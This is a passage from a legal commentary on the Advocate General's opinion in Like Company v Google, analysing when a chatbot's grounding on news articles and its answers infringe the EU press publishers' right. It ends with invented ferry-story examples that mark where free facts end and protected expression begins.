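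If the Court does answer the questions, the society recommends that it consider the fourth, on copying, together with the first, on communication to the public. Both depend on what the user sees, so if the Court treated them separately, it could describe the same chatbot's answer in two incompatible ways. Szpunar groups them and treats the training questions separately.

The society's larger worry is that a rash decision could "push Europe towards a licensing economy" in which mostly non-European multinationals offer AI as a service. Google can afford to negotiate with hundreds of publishers, but a start-up in Budapest probably can't, and publishers have little reason to spend time on a customer that can pay them only a few hundred euros. Licensing could therefore protect the largest AI companies from competition. The society adds that licensing would not solve the problems of creators' consent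 or revenue distribution.

This is a good argument against requiring a licence for every article that a chatbot fetches, but a less clear one for making all summaries free. A company needs web search to answer questions about the news, and Google already has it. Free use would save a new competitor the licence fees, but the competitor would still have to build a search index or buy search results. If only recognisable reuse required a licence, small companies could avoid most of the fees by limiting their answers to the facts, though they would need software that did this reliably.

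### Guadamuz on the hearing

In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (2026), Andres Guadamuz objected to a line of questioning by Szpunar that he had seen in the recording of the hearing. Guadamuz is a legal scholar at the University of Sussex and one of the six academics who wrote the Google-funded article.

The exchange was about which country's law applies when a company trains a model abroad. Google said that Hungarian law could apply to a chatbot's output in Hungary but not to training elsewhere. It said the Court should analyse each act separately. Szpunar suggested that the Court might have to consider the whole series of actions that led to an infringement, as it had in an earlier case about design rights. He compared the situation to someone copying a book without permission in one country and distributing it in another.

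Guadamuz thought this comparison misleading, because a model leaves the first country, not a copy of the book. A closer comparison would be a person who reads a copy in one country, then travels to another and recites or summarises it. The summary may or may not infringe, but it is a separate act from the original copying. If courts treated the two as one act, they could find that an answer infringed because of what happened in training, even if the answer contained no protected expression.

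The objection is sound, and it applies to the press publishers' right as well as to copyright. It has less force against Szpunar's opinion, which distinguishes training from grounding, although Guadamuz had noticed him using "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably at the hearing.

The distinction also makes Google's position harder in this case. In grounding, Gemini works from the text of the article rather than from what it retained in training. Guadamuz accepts that an answer may draw on the live web and have no connection with training. If so, Gemini's training is largely irrelevant, and Google has to justify what the system did with the article it fetched.

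## The Advocate General on fetching the article

Szpunar accepts that grounding may involve technical copies, but he does not think a chatbot company needs permission for every article its system fetches. In his view, whether these copies infringe the press publishers' right depends mainly on whether the system accessed the article lawfully.

Before he addresses copying, the Advocate General has to establish that the Hungarian court's questions about Gemini's answers are relevant to its case. To do so, he has to decide whether Gemini plausibly used the articles, whether EU law applies to what happened, and whether Article 15(1) covers this kind of use.

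### Did Gemini fetch the articles?

Szpunar looks at Like Company's status and the vagueness of the request and, unlike the Commission, considers the reference admissible overall. His presumption that Google used the company's articles applies to the chatbot's answers but not to training.

The way the product works supports this presumption. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), a chatbot of this kind usually retrieves press articles when someone asks about current events. The request for the dolphin summary also named the website. According to a ChatGPT analysis that Hetzscholdt (2026) published in *In Like Company v Google, Advocate General Szpunar argues that AI training*, Szpunar found retrieval more plausible than recall from training. An AI-written summary is weak authority for what a long legal opinion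 contains, but the comparison makes sense here because a model is unlikely to retain much detail from a short piece on a local news site.

A presumption is enough at this stage because the Court of Justice normally assumes that a national court's questions are relevant, and declines to answer only if they plainly have no bearing on the dispute. Google can still contest in the Budapest court whether Gemini obtained the article. If the records showed that it never did, Like Company's complaint about the dolphin answer would probably fail.

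### Servers in other countries

Intellectual property rights are territorial, so Hungarian law governs copying in Hungary and American law governs copying in the United States. This can make it hard to determine which law applies to a chatbot's copying. Like Company's articles are in Hungarian and it is suing Google's Irish subsidiary, but the computers that fetch and process a page could be almost anywhere.

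Szpunar concludes that Article 15(1) "may legitimately regulate the matter" without breaching the principle of territoriality. He had earlier taken a broad view of this subject in *Grand Production*, a case about a streaming platform that retransmitted television broadcasts. According to The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, he indicated that a Member State's copyright law could apply if people in the EU had access to the programmes, even though the original broadcast was directed at a non-EU country. The Court never ruled on the point because the national court withdrew its questions.

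Gemini's answer seems an easier case than those broadcasts, because a service that answers questions in Hungarian about Hungarian news is fairly clearly meant for people in Hungary, among others. The technical copies are harder to connect to Hungary, because they stay on the server and nobody in Hungary receives them. Szpunar suggested at the hearing that the Court might consider the whole series of acts, which could provide that connection. Guadamuz's objection to this is weaker for grounding than for training, because the system fetches the page and answers within seconds, in response to the same request.

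The judges also asked whether training abroad escapes EU copyright rules, according to *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges* (Preiss, 2026). Szpunar discusses this separately, among the questions he thinks the Court should not answer. If the judges follow him, their ruling could cover a chatbot that fetches Hungarian news through a server in California but leave open whether EU law protects anyone against training there.

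### Grounding as an "online use"

Article 15(1) is limited to "online use", which the Directive does not define. Szpunar concludes that grounding is such a use. As KIberblick points out, this brings grounding within the scope of the right but does not by itself make it an infringement.

The Advocate General's conclusion seems correct. The system receives the user's request over the internet, takes the article from the web or from an index of the web, and sends the answer back over the internet. It would be strange if publishers had a right against an aggregator that displayed an article's first paragraph but not against a chatbot that displayed the whole article.

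The boundary is less clear for copies that a search engine makes in advance. A crawler may store an article days before anyone asks about it, and the chatbot may then work from the stored text. This probably still counts as online use, because the stored copy serves an online service that will retrieve it on request. Otherwise a provider could avoid the right by fetching everything early.

Szpunar adds that the use in this case is not "manifestly free" under Article 15(1), which means that the Court cannot dismiss the claim at a glance by pointing to an exemption, such as the one for very short extracts. This is a low threshold, and Gemini's answer may still turn out not to need permission.

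### Why training is different

In Szpunar's view, training is not an online use, so a press publisher could not rely on Article 15 against it even with proof that its articles were in the training data. He calls the training questions hypothetical both for this reason and because such proof is lacking. He discusses them anyway and concludes that training involves copying but that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. Schrepel notes that Szpunar accepts, at points 122 and 135, that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue.

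The permission has two limits, according to KIberblick. Developers need lawful access, so they may not collect texts from obvious pirate sites or get round technical protection. Rightholders can also opt out of having their online material used, but only in a machine-readable form. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended, Google's own opt-out signal, and he thinks that even a website's terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. A Google spokesperson, quoted in AFP's *IA* (2026), emphasised Szpunar's recognition that EU law allows training on publicly accessible information, which is accurate, but the quoted statement omits the opt-out.

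### When technical copies infringe

While preparing an answer, a system may hold an article's full text in a cache, in working memory or as tokens in the model's input. Any of these could count as a reproduction. Szpunar writes that such copies are "legally relevant or freely permitted", depending on the circumstances.

Access matters most at this stage. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the Advocate General's view, one factor is whether the chatbot reached the publication unlawfully, in particular by circumventing effective technical measures that restrict access to it or its extraction. The other is whether the answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression. Rijo and Schrepel both understand these as alternatives, so either would be enough for infringement.

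Suppose a financial newspaper reports behind a paywall that a bank is about to cut 2,000 jobs. A chatbot gets past the paywall, copies the report and tells a user about the planned cuts in one sentence. On Szpunar's approach, the chatbot's provider may have infringed the newspaper's right, even though the sentence contains only a fact. A subscriber could post the same sentence online, and a second chatbot could lawfully take it from that post.

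The infringement lies in copying the newspaper's text after getting past the paywall. The facts themselves are not protected, so anyone can still report the news about the bank. Like the publishers' broader argument, this reasoning makes infringement depend on what happens inside the system, but it is easier to defend because the provider can control whether its software bypasses access barriers.

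The words "in particular" also suggest that getting round a barrier is only one example of unlawful access. Another example might be a chatbot fetching the newspaper's report from a pirate site that has no paywall. Szpunar would treat an obvious pirate site as an unlawful source for training, and it is hard to see why grounding should be treated differently, though the press release does not mention this case.

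According to Schrepel, Szpunar writes at point 234 that chatbots that circumvent restrictions threaten publishers and add little value. The threat is real, because a newspaper with a paywall sells access to its articles, and a chatbot that bypasses the paywall gives some of their content away. The claim about value is more doubtful, since someone who can't afford a subscription might find the answer about the bank extremely useful. A better objection is that the provider could have paid for access like everyone else, and that fewer newspapers will fund such reporting if AI providers don't have to pay.

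### Which provision frees the other copies?

If the chatbot accessed the article lawfully, the technical copies may not need the publisher's permission. The press release does not identify the provision that would exempt them. Google relies on two exceptions, and the choice between them matters in practice because only the text and data mining exception lets a publisher opt out.

The exception for temporary copies is in Article 5(1) of Directive 2001/29. It applies to a copy that meets all of these conditions:

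- It is temporary, and either transient or incidental.
- It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
- Its sole purpose is to enable a lawful use, or an intermediary's transmission of the material in a network between other people.
- It has no independent economic significance.

An older case gives Google some support on the lawful use condition. Infopaq, the Danish company whose eleven-word extracts led to the ruling on originality, also prepared summaries of newspaper articles for its customers, using software that copied the articles. In its second Infopaq decision, in 2012, the Court of Justice held that drafting such summaries was a lawful use even though the newspapers had not authorised it, because neither EU nor Danish law restricted it. By the same reasoning, copies that a chatbot makes to report an article's facts could serve a lawful use too.

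*Infopaq* is only partly comparable, because the Court decided it under copyright law, years before publishers had a right of their own, and Infopaq's summaries went to businesses that paid for media monitoring. Article 5(1) would also be hard to apply to text kept in a search index for weeks, since a transient copy must be deleted once it is no longer needed for the process. If Gemini worked from such an index, Google would have to justify the stored copy on another ground.

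The text and data mining exception does not require copies to be so short-lived. It covers copies of "lawfully accessible" material, wording that closely resembles Szpunar's condition about access. The resemblance is weak evidence that he applied this exception to grounding, because unlawful sources are a problem under Article 5(1) as well. In 2017, for example, the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to apply Article 5(1) to temporary copies made when people streamed films from unlicensed websites. The Court mentions the text and data mining exception only in its account of training, so the published summaries are not enough to conclude that Szpunar extends it to grounding.

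There is a textual argument that he could. Article 4(1) lists the press publishers' right among the rights that the exception limits. The legislators must therefore have expected some text and data mining to fall within that right, which covers only online uses. If Szpunar is correct that training is not an online use, the reference to Article 15(1) must concern some other kind of mining. Grounding is one candidate, though a media monitoring service that searches the day's news for a client's name is a more obvious one.

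The conditions of the text and data mining exception suggest that it does not cover these copies. According to Managing IP's *AI chatbots and copyright*, published before the opinion, the copies must be made solely for text and data mining. A system that fetches one article and retells it to a reader analyses the text but also delivers a product based on it, so its copies serve more than one purpose.

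Alternatively, Szpunar may think no exception is necessary. The press release presents lawful access as a factor in whether the use comes within the reproduction right at all. On a literal reading, a harmless technical copy would fall outside the right. That would be surprising, because the exception for temporary copies would then rarely be needed. But the press release is a short document for journalists, so its wording is not a sound basis for a theory of copying.

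### Paywalls, bot blocks and robots.txt

The press release gives a paywall as its example of an effective measure. However, the rule also covers measures that restrict extraction, which Rijo describes as a block on bots. A website can therefore be open to human readers and still keep machines out, for instance by refusing requests from a known crawler or requiring visitors to pass a test that software usually fails.

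EU copyright law already has a definition that would fit here. Under Article 6 of Directive 2001/29, which also applies to the press publishers' right, a technological measure is effective if the rightholder controls the use of the material through something like access control or encryption, and this achieves the intended protection. The measure doesn't have to be unbreakable, because otherwise any successful circumvention would show that the measure had not been effective.

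Even with a definition, some paywall cases will be hard to decide. On certain news sites, the server sends the whole article to every visitor, and a script in the browser then hides most of it from people who have not paid. A crawler that doesn't run scripts receives the full text without doing anything unusual. The publisher clearly meant to restrict access, but it's debatable whether the crawler circumvented the paywall. A newspaper may also let a search engine's crawler through its paywall so that people can find its articles. If the same company then used the stored text in its chatbot, it would not have circumvented the paywall, but it would have used the access for something the newspaper had not agreed to. The word "unlawfully" is broad enough to cover this, but a court would have to decide whether it does.

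Robots.txt is the most important uncertain case, because it is easy to set up and many websites already use it. The published accounts of the opinion don't settle whether ignoring it makes access for grounding unlawful. The file is only a request that crawlers stay away and does not block them, so it is hard to call it access control or to say that a crawler that ignores it has circumvented a barrier. In *VG Bild-Kunst*, a 2021 case about websites that embed images from other sites, the Court held that a copyright holder who wants to limit consent to such embedding must use effective technological measures, partly because internet users would otherwise struggle to find out what the copyright holder had permitted.

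That concern is weaker for chatbots. An ordinary person who embeds a picture can't be expected to investigate its licensing terms, whereas a crawler can read robots.txt in a fraction of a second, and the file exists for crawlers to read. Szpunar's language also leaves room for a more generous view of robots.txt. In a passage from point 227 that Schrepel quotes, he refers to robots.txt "or other measures designed to block those bots", which seems to group the file with technical blocks. But he was writing about consent, and it would be a stretch to treat the passage as a ruling on what is effective.

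Whether a publisher can opt out of the technical copying depends on which exception applies, which is unresolved. If the text and data mining exception covers the copies, a publisher can opt out with a suitable machine-readable reservation, and Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid form of reservation for training. If the exception for temporary copies covers them, there is no opt-out, and robots.txt would help only if ignoring it counted as unlawful access. A technical block is therefore safer than relying on robots.txt, provided the publisher can accept that blocking Google's crawler may affect its place in search results.

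### Why an open page is not consent

Szpunar rejects Google's argument about implied consent at point 227. His reason, as Schrepel reports it, is that blocking the bots Google uses for both search and its chatbot may affect how a publisher's site appears in search engines. Leaving the page open may therefore show only that the publisher wants readers to find it.

This is a strong reply to Google, because a publisher's silence is poor evidence of agreement when objecting would cause it substantial, unrelated harm. The reply is weaker against a company that runs a separate crawler for its chatbot, because a publisher could block that crawler without affecting search. It would also be somewhat weaker against Google if publishers could opt out of grounding without affecting search. Google told AFP after the opinion that it offers publishers many controls, including a way to object to the use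 of their content. KIberblick reports a recent initiative in which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a shared robots.txt signal against AI training, but says the signal does not cover grounding.

Even if an opt-out worked perfectly, a publisher that didn't use it would not thereby have consented. The press publishers' right is exclusive, so a user normally needs permission first, whether or not the owner has objected. The Court applied this principle to copyright in 2018, when it held that a school's website could not display a photograph without the photographer's permission, even though a travel site already showed it to all visitors. Under an exception with an opt-out, like the one for text and data mining, the owner does have to object, but that is because legislators decided so, not because the owner has agreed to anything.

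Szpunar's opinion on the Belgian legislation, from later in November, fits this approach. The Court of Justice of the European Union reports his view that the right does not apply when publishers themselves make their publications available on an online service. A newspaper that posts an article on a social network can't then complain under Article 15 that the network displays the post. Like Company, by contrast, put the dolphin article on its own website, not on Gemini, and any system that fetched it from there did so on Google's initiative.

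The rejection of implied consent gives Like Company only limited help, though, because consent matters only for acts that the law reserves to the publisher, and technical copies of a lawfully accessed page may not require it. Rijo notes that balatonkornyeke.hu had no paywall, so unless the site blocked bots in some other way, Like Company will struggle to show that Gemini reached its article unlawfully. Its claim about the dolphin summary would then depend on how much of the article's form of expression the answer reused.

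## The Advocate General on when an answer copies the article

A chatbot's answer can infringe the press publishers' right even if the chatbot fetched the article lawfully. Szpunar treats the answer separately from the technical copies, under a heading about whether it "constitutes, in itself, a reproduction" of the article.

According to the CJEU's press release, the Advocate General considers that a provider does not need the publisher's permission for an answer that only reports facts from the article. An answer is a reproduction, and requires permission, if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to the point that a user who has read the answer no longer needs to open the original.

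### Recognisable reuse and substitution

This test has two elements, recognisable reuse and substitution. A judge can look for recognisable reuse by comparing the article with the answer. Substitution depends on whether the reader still has a reason to open the article.

An answer infringes only if it meets both conditions. A complete list of an article's facts may leave readers no reason to visit the publisher's site, but it does not infringe because it reuses none of the article's expression. An answer that repeats a columnist's best joke reuses recognisable expression, but it does not infringe either, because anyone who wants the argument still has to read the column.

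The words "to the point that" connect the two elements, making substitution a measure of how much expression the answer has reused. On the better reading, the reused expression must itself be extensive enough to take the article's place. Suppose an answer lists every fact in an article and borrows one striking phrase. The phrase is recognisable, but the reader no longer needs the article because the answer supplies its facts. If that were enough, one borrowed phrase would give the publisher control over an answer made almost entirely of material anyone may use.

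Commentators describe the measure slightly differently. Rijo writes of an answer that copies the article's way of telling the story "so closely" that the reader can skip the article, and Schrepel of expression that is "recognisable to the point that the reader can dispense with the original". Both emphasise how strong the resemblance is. But the amount of reused expression has to count as well, because even an exact copy of one sentence rarely replaces a whole article.

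Some reports did not mention recognisable reuse. According to the opening summary of *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026), in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, an AI provider infringes a publisher's rights if its answer becomes a substitute for reading the article. That would be a far broader rule, because a publisher could win by proving that it had lost a visit. It would also fit poorly with the rest of the opinion. Schrepel reports that Szpunar accepts, at point 130, that copyright does not protect against competition as such.

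The press release doesn't specify whose need counts. One person may want only the outcome of a council vote, while another wants to know how each councillor justified it, so the same answer could replace the article for the first person but not the second. EU law often handles this kind of problem by imagining a standard person, such as the average consumer in trade mark law, and a court could use a typical reader here. It would also have to decide whether "need" means what readers want or what they ought to want. Opening the article was the only way to discover that the dolphin pool Gemini described was imaginary, but someone who believed Gemini's account would have seen no need to open it.

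### Lawful access does not excuse the answer

There are good reasons to agree with Rijo and Schrepel that a publisher only has to prove either unlawful access or recognisable reuse, although the press release could be read as requiring both.

If a publisher had to prove both, a chatbot could display the full text of any article that was free to read, because it would have reached the article lawfully. The right would then be nearly worthless to a publisher without a paywall, such as Like Company. The phrase "in itself" in the opinion's heading also indicates that Szpunar assesses the answer separately from the copying that came before it. On the separate right of making available to the public, the press release mentions only recognisable expression in the answers, not how the chatbot reached the articles.

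The two routes to infringement require different evidence. To prove unlawful access, a publisher needs to know how the provider's software handled a paywall or a block. To prove that the answer infringes, the publisher can begin with a screenshot of it and its own article. It still has to show that the answer derives from the article, but if a grounded answer follows six paragraphs of the article in the same order, with the same asides, the resemblance is good evidence of that.

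### From investment to form of expression

Szpunar bases the test on the right's purpose, which he sees as protecting the investment in producing a press publication without giving publishers a monopoly over the news. He concludes that the right covers only the publication's specific form of expression.

This argument, as the press release summarises it, has a gap, because publishers also invest in finding out the facts. Article 2(4) helps to fill it by defining a press publication as a collection composed mainly of "literary works of a journalistic nature", so the right mainly protects writing. Recital 57 excludes mere facts. Together, these provisions suggest that the legislators wanted to reward the whole investment by giving publishers control over one product of it, the writing.

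The Court of Justice drew a similar line in *British Horseracing Board*, a 2004 case about a bookmaker that used racing data. The case concerned the EU right that protects investment in databases. The Court held that only investment in obtaining existing data, checking it or presenting it could earn protection, and that money spent on creating the data, such as deciding which horses would run in a race, did not count. The comparison isn't exact, since reporters mostly discover facts rather than create them. But the case shows that a right can exist because of an investment without covering everything the investment paid for.

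Since the right covers an article's form of expression, Szpunar has to decide how far an answer must depart from that form to avoid copying it. He rejects a test of exact copying, which would be the simplest and is close to what Google-funded academics have argued for. The broad legal definition of reproduction supports him because it includes partial copies in any form. A service that changes the words but keeps the article's structure, emphasis and turns of phrase has arguably copied it in part.

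For the Advocate General, though, paraphrase alone does not determine whether an answer infringes. A paraphrase can keep only the facts, leaving nothing recognisable of the article's form of expression.

### How the exemptions fit in

Szpunar's preliminary finding that the use is "not manifestly free" under Article 15(1) is easy to accept. The user's request may have been private, but a company supplied the answer. An answer of several sentences is also not obviously a hyperlink, a few individual words or a very short extract.

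The exemption for very short extracts and the substitution requirement both allow uses that are unlikely to do much damage to publishers' investments. In most cases they should lead to the same result, because a copied fragment of ten words will seldom replace the article it came from.

If the opening sentence of a short news item contains everything that most people want to know, a chatbot that copied it would be reusing the article's expression and removing the need to read on. But the sentence might still be a very short extract. The exemption for such extracts should then prevail, since it is in Article 15 itself, although a publisher could reply that, under recital 58, courts should keep the right effective. The exemption does not help Google when an answer retells most of an article in recognisable form, even if it contains no long quotation.

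### Four earlier rulings

The press release cites only legislation, not earlier judgments. But four earlier rulings bear on the test, and Szpunar was the Advocate General in all but *Infopaq*. The word "recognisable" probably comes from *Pelham*, and *CV-Online Latvia* probably influenced the idea of substitution. These are inferences from the wording and his earlier work.

| Case | Right | What the defendant must have taken | Is harm required? |
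|---|---|---|---|
| *Infopaq* (2009) | Authors' copyright | A part that expresses the author's own creativity, which can be as short as 11 words | No |
| *Pelham* (2019) | Record producers' right | Any sample, unless it is in a modified form that listeners cannot recognise | No |
| *CV-Online Latvia* (2021) | Database makers' right | All or a substantial part of the database's contents | Yes, a risk to recovering the investment |
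| *Mio* and *konektra* (2025) | Authors' copyright | Creative elements that remain recognisable | No |
| Szpunar's proposal in *Like Company* (2026) | Press publishers' right | The article's form of expression, in recognisable form | Yes, the answer must replace the article |

In *Infopaq*, the extracts consisted of a search term and the five words on either side of it. The Court held that words on their own are not protected, but that an author can show creativity in choosing, ordering and combining them. Part of an article is therefore protected if it contains some of that creativity, and the publisher doesn't have to prove that anyone stopped reading the newspaper.

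In *Mio* and *konektra*, manufacturers of tables and modular shelving accused other companies of copying their designs, and in *Mio* a Swedish court asked how to decide whether one object infringes the copyright in another. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *AG Szpunar's opinion in Mio/konektra* (2025) reports that Szpunar rejected the test from design law, which compares the overall impression that two objects make. He started from *Infopaq*, under which copying even a small original part can be enough to infringe, and added the requirement from *Pelham* that the part be recognisable. In December 2025 the Court agreed that the test is whether the defendant has recognisably reproduced the work's creative elements.

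Overall impression would be an especially bad test for news. Two reports of the same fire leave much the same impression because they describe the same event, so the second newspaper to publish would always appear to have copied the first. Under a recognisability test, the court would at least look at what the first reporter contributed beyond the events themselves.

A commentary carried by Kangxin, a Chinese intellectual property firm, called the borrowing from *Pelham* "problematic", arguing that *Pelham* concerned a related right (a right that protects a contribution other than authorship) and should not replace the established test for copyright. Whether or not this objection holds for copyright in furniture, it does not count against using recognisability in *Like Company*, because the press publishers' right is itself a related right.

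The same commentary quotes a qualification from Szpunar's opinion in the furniture case: changing the uncreative elements of a work does not prevent a finding of infringement if the creative elements are still recognisable. Moving the date to the end of a summary, for example, would do little to help a chatbot provider if the summary otherwise retold the story in the newspaper's manner.

### What *Pelham* and *CV-Online Latvia* add

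According to MLex, a legal news service, the two-second sample in *Pelham* appeared in a 1997 hip hop song by the producers Moses Pelham and Martin Haas. Szpunar advised the Court in 2018 that taking any sample from a recording without permission infringed the right of the recording's producer. The Court instead allowed an artist to use a sample in a new work if it was modified so that the ear can't recognise it, partly because such sampling would not interfere with the producer's chance of a satisfactory return on the investment.

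The Court therefore introduced recognisability to limit a right that might otherwise have covered every fragment. It had to balance that right against the freedom of the arts. Szpunar similarly has to balance publishers' rights against the freedom to receive and impart information, and he argues in a separate part of the opinion that his interpretation is fair to both.

But *Pelham* supports only part of his test. A recognisable two-second sample infringes even though nobody would play it instead of the song. The judgment does discuss replacement, but under the record producer's separate right to control the distribution of copies. There the Court held that a record is a copy of another only if it contains all or a substantial part of the other, because only such a record is meant to replace lawful copies. Szpunar in effect combines recognisability and replacement under the reproduction right.

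The comparison with music is also imperfect. Bonadio and colleagues liken a paraphrase to another band's new recording of a song, which the first record's producer can't prevent. Google's position would be strong if the press publishers' right protected only the exact string of words, the nearest equivalent to recorded sounds. But Szpunar's "form of expression" is broader and closer to what copyright protects, so he seems to take the threshold from the law on recordings and the protected object from copyright.

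*CV-Online Latvia* provides better support for including substitution. A specialised search engine copied and indexed job advertisements from the database on CV-Online's website so that its users could search several such sites at once. Each result linked to the original advertisement. The Court held that the database's maker could prohibit the copying and indexing only if they harmed its investment, by creating a risk that it would be unable to recover its costs through the database's normal operation. It reasoned that competitors and users also have an interest in access to information and in new products based on it.

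As in Szpunar's test, harm was an additional condition that limited the right, and the claimant still had to show that the defendant had taken something protected. But the database right protects a substantial part of a database's contents whatever form they take, and those contents can consist entirely of facts. If the Court simply applied *CV-Online Latvia* to news articles, publishers might be able to control a sufficiently complete list of the facts in them. Szpunar avoids this by also requiring recognisable expression.

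### Why a right based on investment may need its own test

In copyright, originality determines both which parts of a text are protected and the minimum someone must take to infringe. A court can therefore decide whether eleven words are enough to infringe by asking only whether they show the author's creative choices.

Under the press publishers' right, the definition of a press publication does not require any particular passage to be original. The right rewards the publisher's organisational and financial contribution, which is no smaller when the prose is unoriginal. A plain 300-word report of a football match might contain so few creative choices that a copyright claim would be weak. But the publisher still paid somebody to watch the match and write the report, and a chatbot that repeated it almost word for word would take what the publisher had paid for.

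Without originality as the test, the Court needs another way to decide how much reuse infringes the right. Article 15 exempts very short extracts, so the Court can't protect every fragment, as Szpunar once proposed for recordings. The EU legislators didn't set a word limit, although one would be easy to apply. Member States can't fill the gap with their own definitions of the right, because the Court held in its May 2026 Meta ruling that Article 15(1) fully harmonises press publishers' rights. That leaves a standard based on the purpose of the right, and recognisable reuse that replaces the article is a reasonable candidate.

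Requiring reuse to be recognisable can also exclude some commonplace wording from protection, as the originality requirement does in copyright. Nobody could identify an article from the sentence "The council met on Tuesday", so an answer containing those words would not recognisably reuse anything. Thirty equally ordinary sentences in the same order as in the article could be recognisable, because their sequence would be very hard to explain except by copying.

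This answers part of the objection that Article 15 should not be broader than copyright. On Szpunar's approach, the right would be broader than copyright for ordinary prose, which it could protect without originality, but narrower for short creative passages. Under copyright, an author could object to the copying of eleven well-chosen words even if everyone still read the article. This difference in scope is consistent with his 2025 view, as reported by the Court of Justice of the European Union, that press publishers' rights differ in nature from copyright and other related rights. That view is also a reason not to rely too heavily on *Pelham*, which concerned one of those other related rights.

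### Copied passages that do not replace the article

The most serious difficulty with Szpunar's test is that, taken literally, it would allow an answer to copy a lot of text without the publisher's permission, as long as people still needed the article. Suppose a chatbot quotes four paragraphs of a 6,000-word investigation word for word. The form of expression is obviously recognisable, but the reader has seen only a small part of the investigation and may be keener than before to read the rest.

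That is hard to reconcile with the Directive. Reproduction covers copying "in part", and the legislators exempted only *very short* extracts, which implies that longer ones normally need permission whether or not they replace the whole article. News aggregators, which the legislators had in mind when they created the right, often display an opening passage meant to make people click. If aggregators needed no permission whenever people did click, the right would be of little use against them.

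One solution would be to judge what the reader needs by the question they ask. Someone who asks what a witness told the newspaper needs only the paragraphs about that witness, so an answer that copies them could replace the article for that person. This test would cover many partial copies, but it would make infringement depend on how people phrase their questions, and it would not help when a chatbot quotes a long passage to someone who wants the whole story.

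Applying the substitution requirement only to reworded answers would be more consistent with Article 15. It is hard to tell how much of an article's expression survives in a reworded answer, and asking whether the answer can stand in for the article is a sensible way to measure this. When an answer repeats a passage verbatim, a court can see exactly what the chatbot took and ask whether it is a very short extract. However, the press release does not draw this distinction, and its wording seems to apply the same test to both.

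Szpunar may have intended the more generous result. According to Schrepel, he suggests at point 233 that chatbot answers may complement the press rather than replace it. An answer that quotes a passage and sends people to the rest of the article would be an example. But that is a reason for a publisher to agree to the quotation. Since the right is exclusive, the publisher would normally decide whether the extra readers justify allowing the quotation.

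## Where free facts end and protected expression begins

The dolphin answer probably did not infringe Like Company's right. Szpunar ends his analysis with "brief guidance" for the Hungarian court, and Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, the answer does not appear to meet the test. According to the ChatGPT analysis that Hetzscholdt published, Szpunar observes that the answer does not seem to reproduce the article's protected expression.

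The details that Gemini made up count against a finding of copying. In a passage that Rijo quotes, the Opinion lists the pool, its size and the public's reaction among statements "finding no basis in that publication". Gemini can't have taken those details from the article, and the rest is little more than the singer's plan, which is a fact.

The made-up details matter here because they fill so much of the answer that little of it could have been copied from the article. Inventing details is not in itself a defence. If Gemini had closely retold six paragraphs of the article and then added an imaginary pool, it would still have reused those six paragraphs.

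One odd consequence is that a chatbot that gets a story badly wrong is safer under Article 15 than one that reports it well. The press publishers' right protects the investment in a publication, not the publisher's reputation, so a newspaper that a chatbot credits with a false story would have to rely on other law, such as defamation.

Szpunar offers guidance but, as Rzeczpospolita notes, leaves the final assessment to the Hungarian court, which may see the answer differently. The CJEU's summary of that court's request describes the dispute as one about text "partially identical" to the publisher's web page, and Like Company says the answer included fragments of the article. Some overlap is unavoidable when two texts name the same singer, lake and animals. The judges in Budapest can check for further overlap by comparing the answer with the full 579-word article. They would have to do the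 same for any other article Like Company relies on.

### Five answers to one story

The dolphin answer is so far from its source that it is a poor guide to where the line runs. An invented news story allows a closer test. Suppose a local newspaper publishes this on its free website:

> On Monday the ferry bell at Kisrév rang for Ilona Barta, 82, the first passenger in eleven years, since the old ferry sank in 2015. The council voted 6–3 in March to buy a second-hand replacement for €310,000, because a footbridge would have cost nine times as much. Until this week, the only way across the river was a 40-kilometre drive. Residents travel free and visitors pay €2. Péter Somogyi, who voted against the purchase, said the engine was older than he was. Mrs Barta took a cake to her sister, who lives 300 metres away on the opposite bank, and for once it was still warm when it arrived.

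A chatbot fetches the page lawfully, so only its answer can infringe the newspaper's right.

Suppose someone asks whether the Kisrév ferry is running, and the chatbot replies that it has been running since Monday. The press publishers' right does not cover this answer, because it gives one fact in ordinary words. That would be true even if the reader wanted only that fact and the newspaper lost a visit as a result.

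Another person wants to know everything the newspaper reported. The chatbot answers:

> Kisrév has a working ferry again. The council bought it second-hand for €310,000, about a ninth of the price of a footbridge, and councillors approved the purchase in March by six votes to three. One opponent, Péter Somogyi, complained that the engine was older than him. Residents don't pay, but visitors are charged €2. Since the previous ferry sank in 2015, people had had to drive 40 kilometres to reach the other side. The service started on Monday, when a bell rang for the first passenger in eleven years. Ilona Barta, 82, was delivering a cake, still warm, to her sister 300 metres away.

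The answer gives all the facts, but it begins with the council's money and mentions the warm cake in passing instead of ending a small story with it. Under Szpunar's test, the press publishers' right does not cover this answer, although few people who read it would then open the article.

The chatbot could also have stayed much closer to its source:

> The ferry bell in Kisrév rang on Monday for the first time in eleven years, for 82-year-old Ilona Barta, the first person to board since the previous boat sank in 2015. In March, councillors voted six to three to spend €310,000 on a used ferry, because a footbridge would have cost nine times as much. Without a ferry, people had to drive 40 kilometres to get across. Locals ride free and visitors pay €2. Péter Somogyi, who opposed the purchase, said the engine was older than he was. Mrs Barta took a cake to her sister, 300 metres away on the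 far bank, and for once it was still warm when she arrived.

Every sentence in the answer differs from the newspaper's, but anyone who had read the article would recognise it. The answer opens with the unused bell, covers the vote, the detour, the fares and the joke in the same order, and ends with the cake. The facts did not require the chatbot to follow that structure. The answer also gives the reader no reason to visit the newspaper's site. It infringes under Szpunar's test, which is meant to cover answers like this one. KIberblick draws the same practical distinction between summarising facts and retelling an article while staying close to its text.

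In a fourth answer, the chatbot reports that the ferry has reopened, quotes the first sentence of the newspaper's article and links to it. The sentence has eleven words, as many as the extracts in *Infopaq*, and a court might well find it original enough for copyright, so the journalist might have a claim. The newspaper seems to have no claim under its own right. Readers would recognise the sentence, but they would still need the article to learn who paid for the ferry or what it costs to use, and the sentence is probably also a very short extract.

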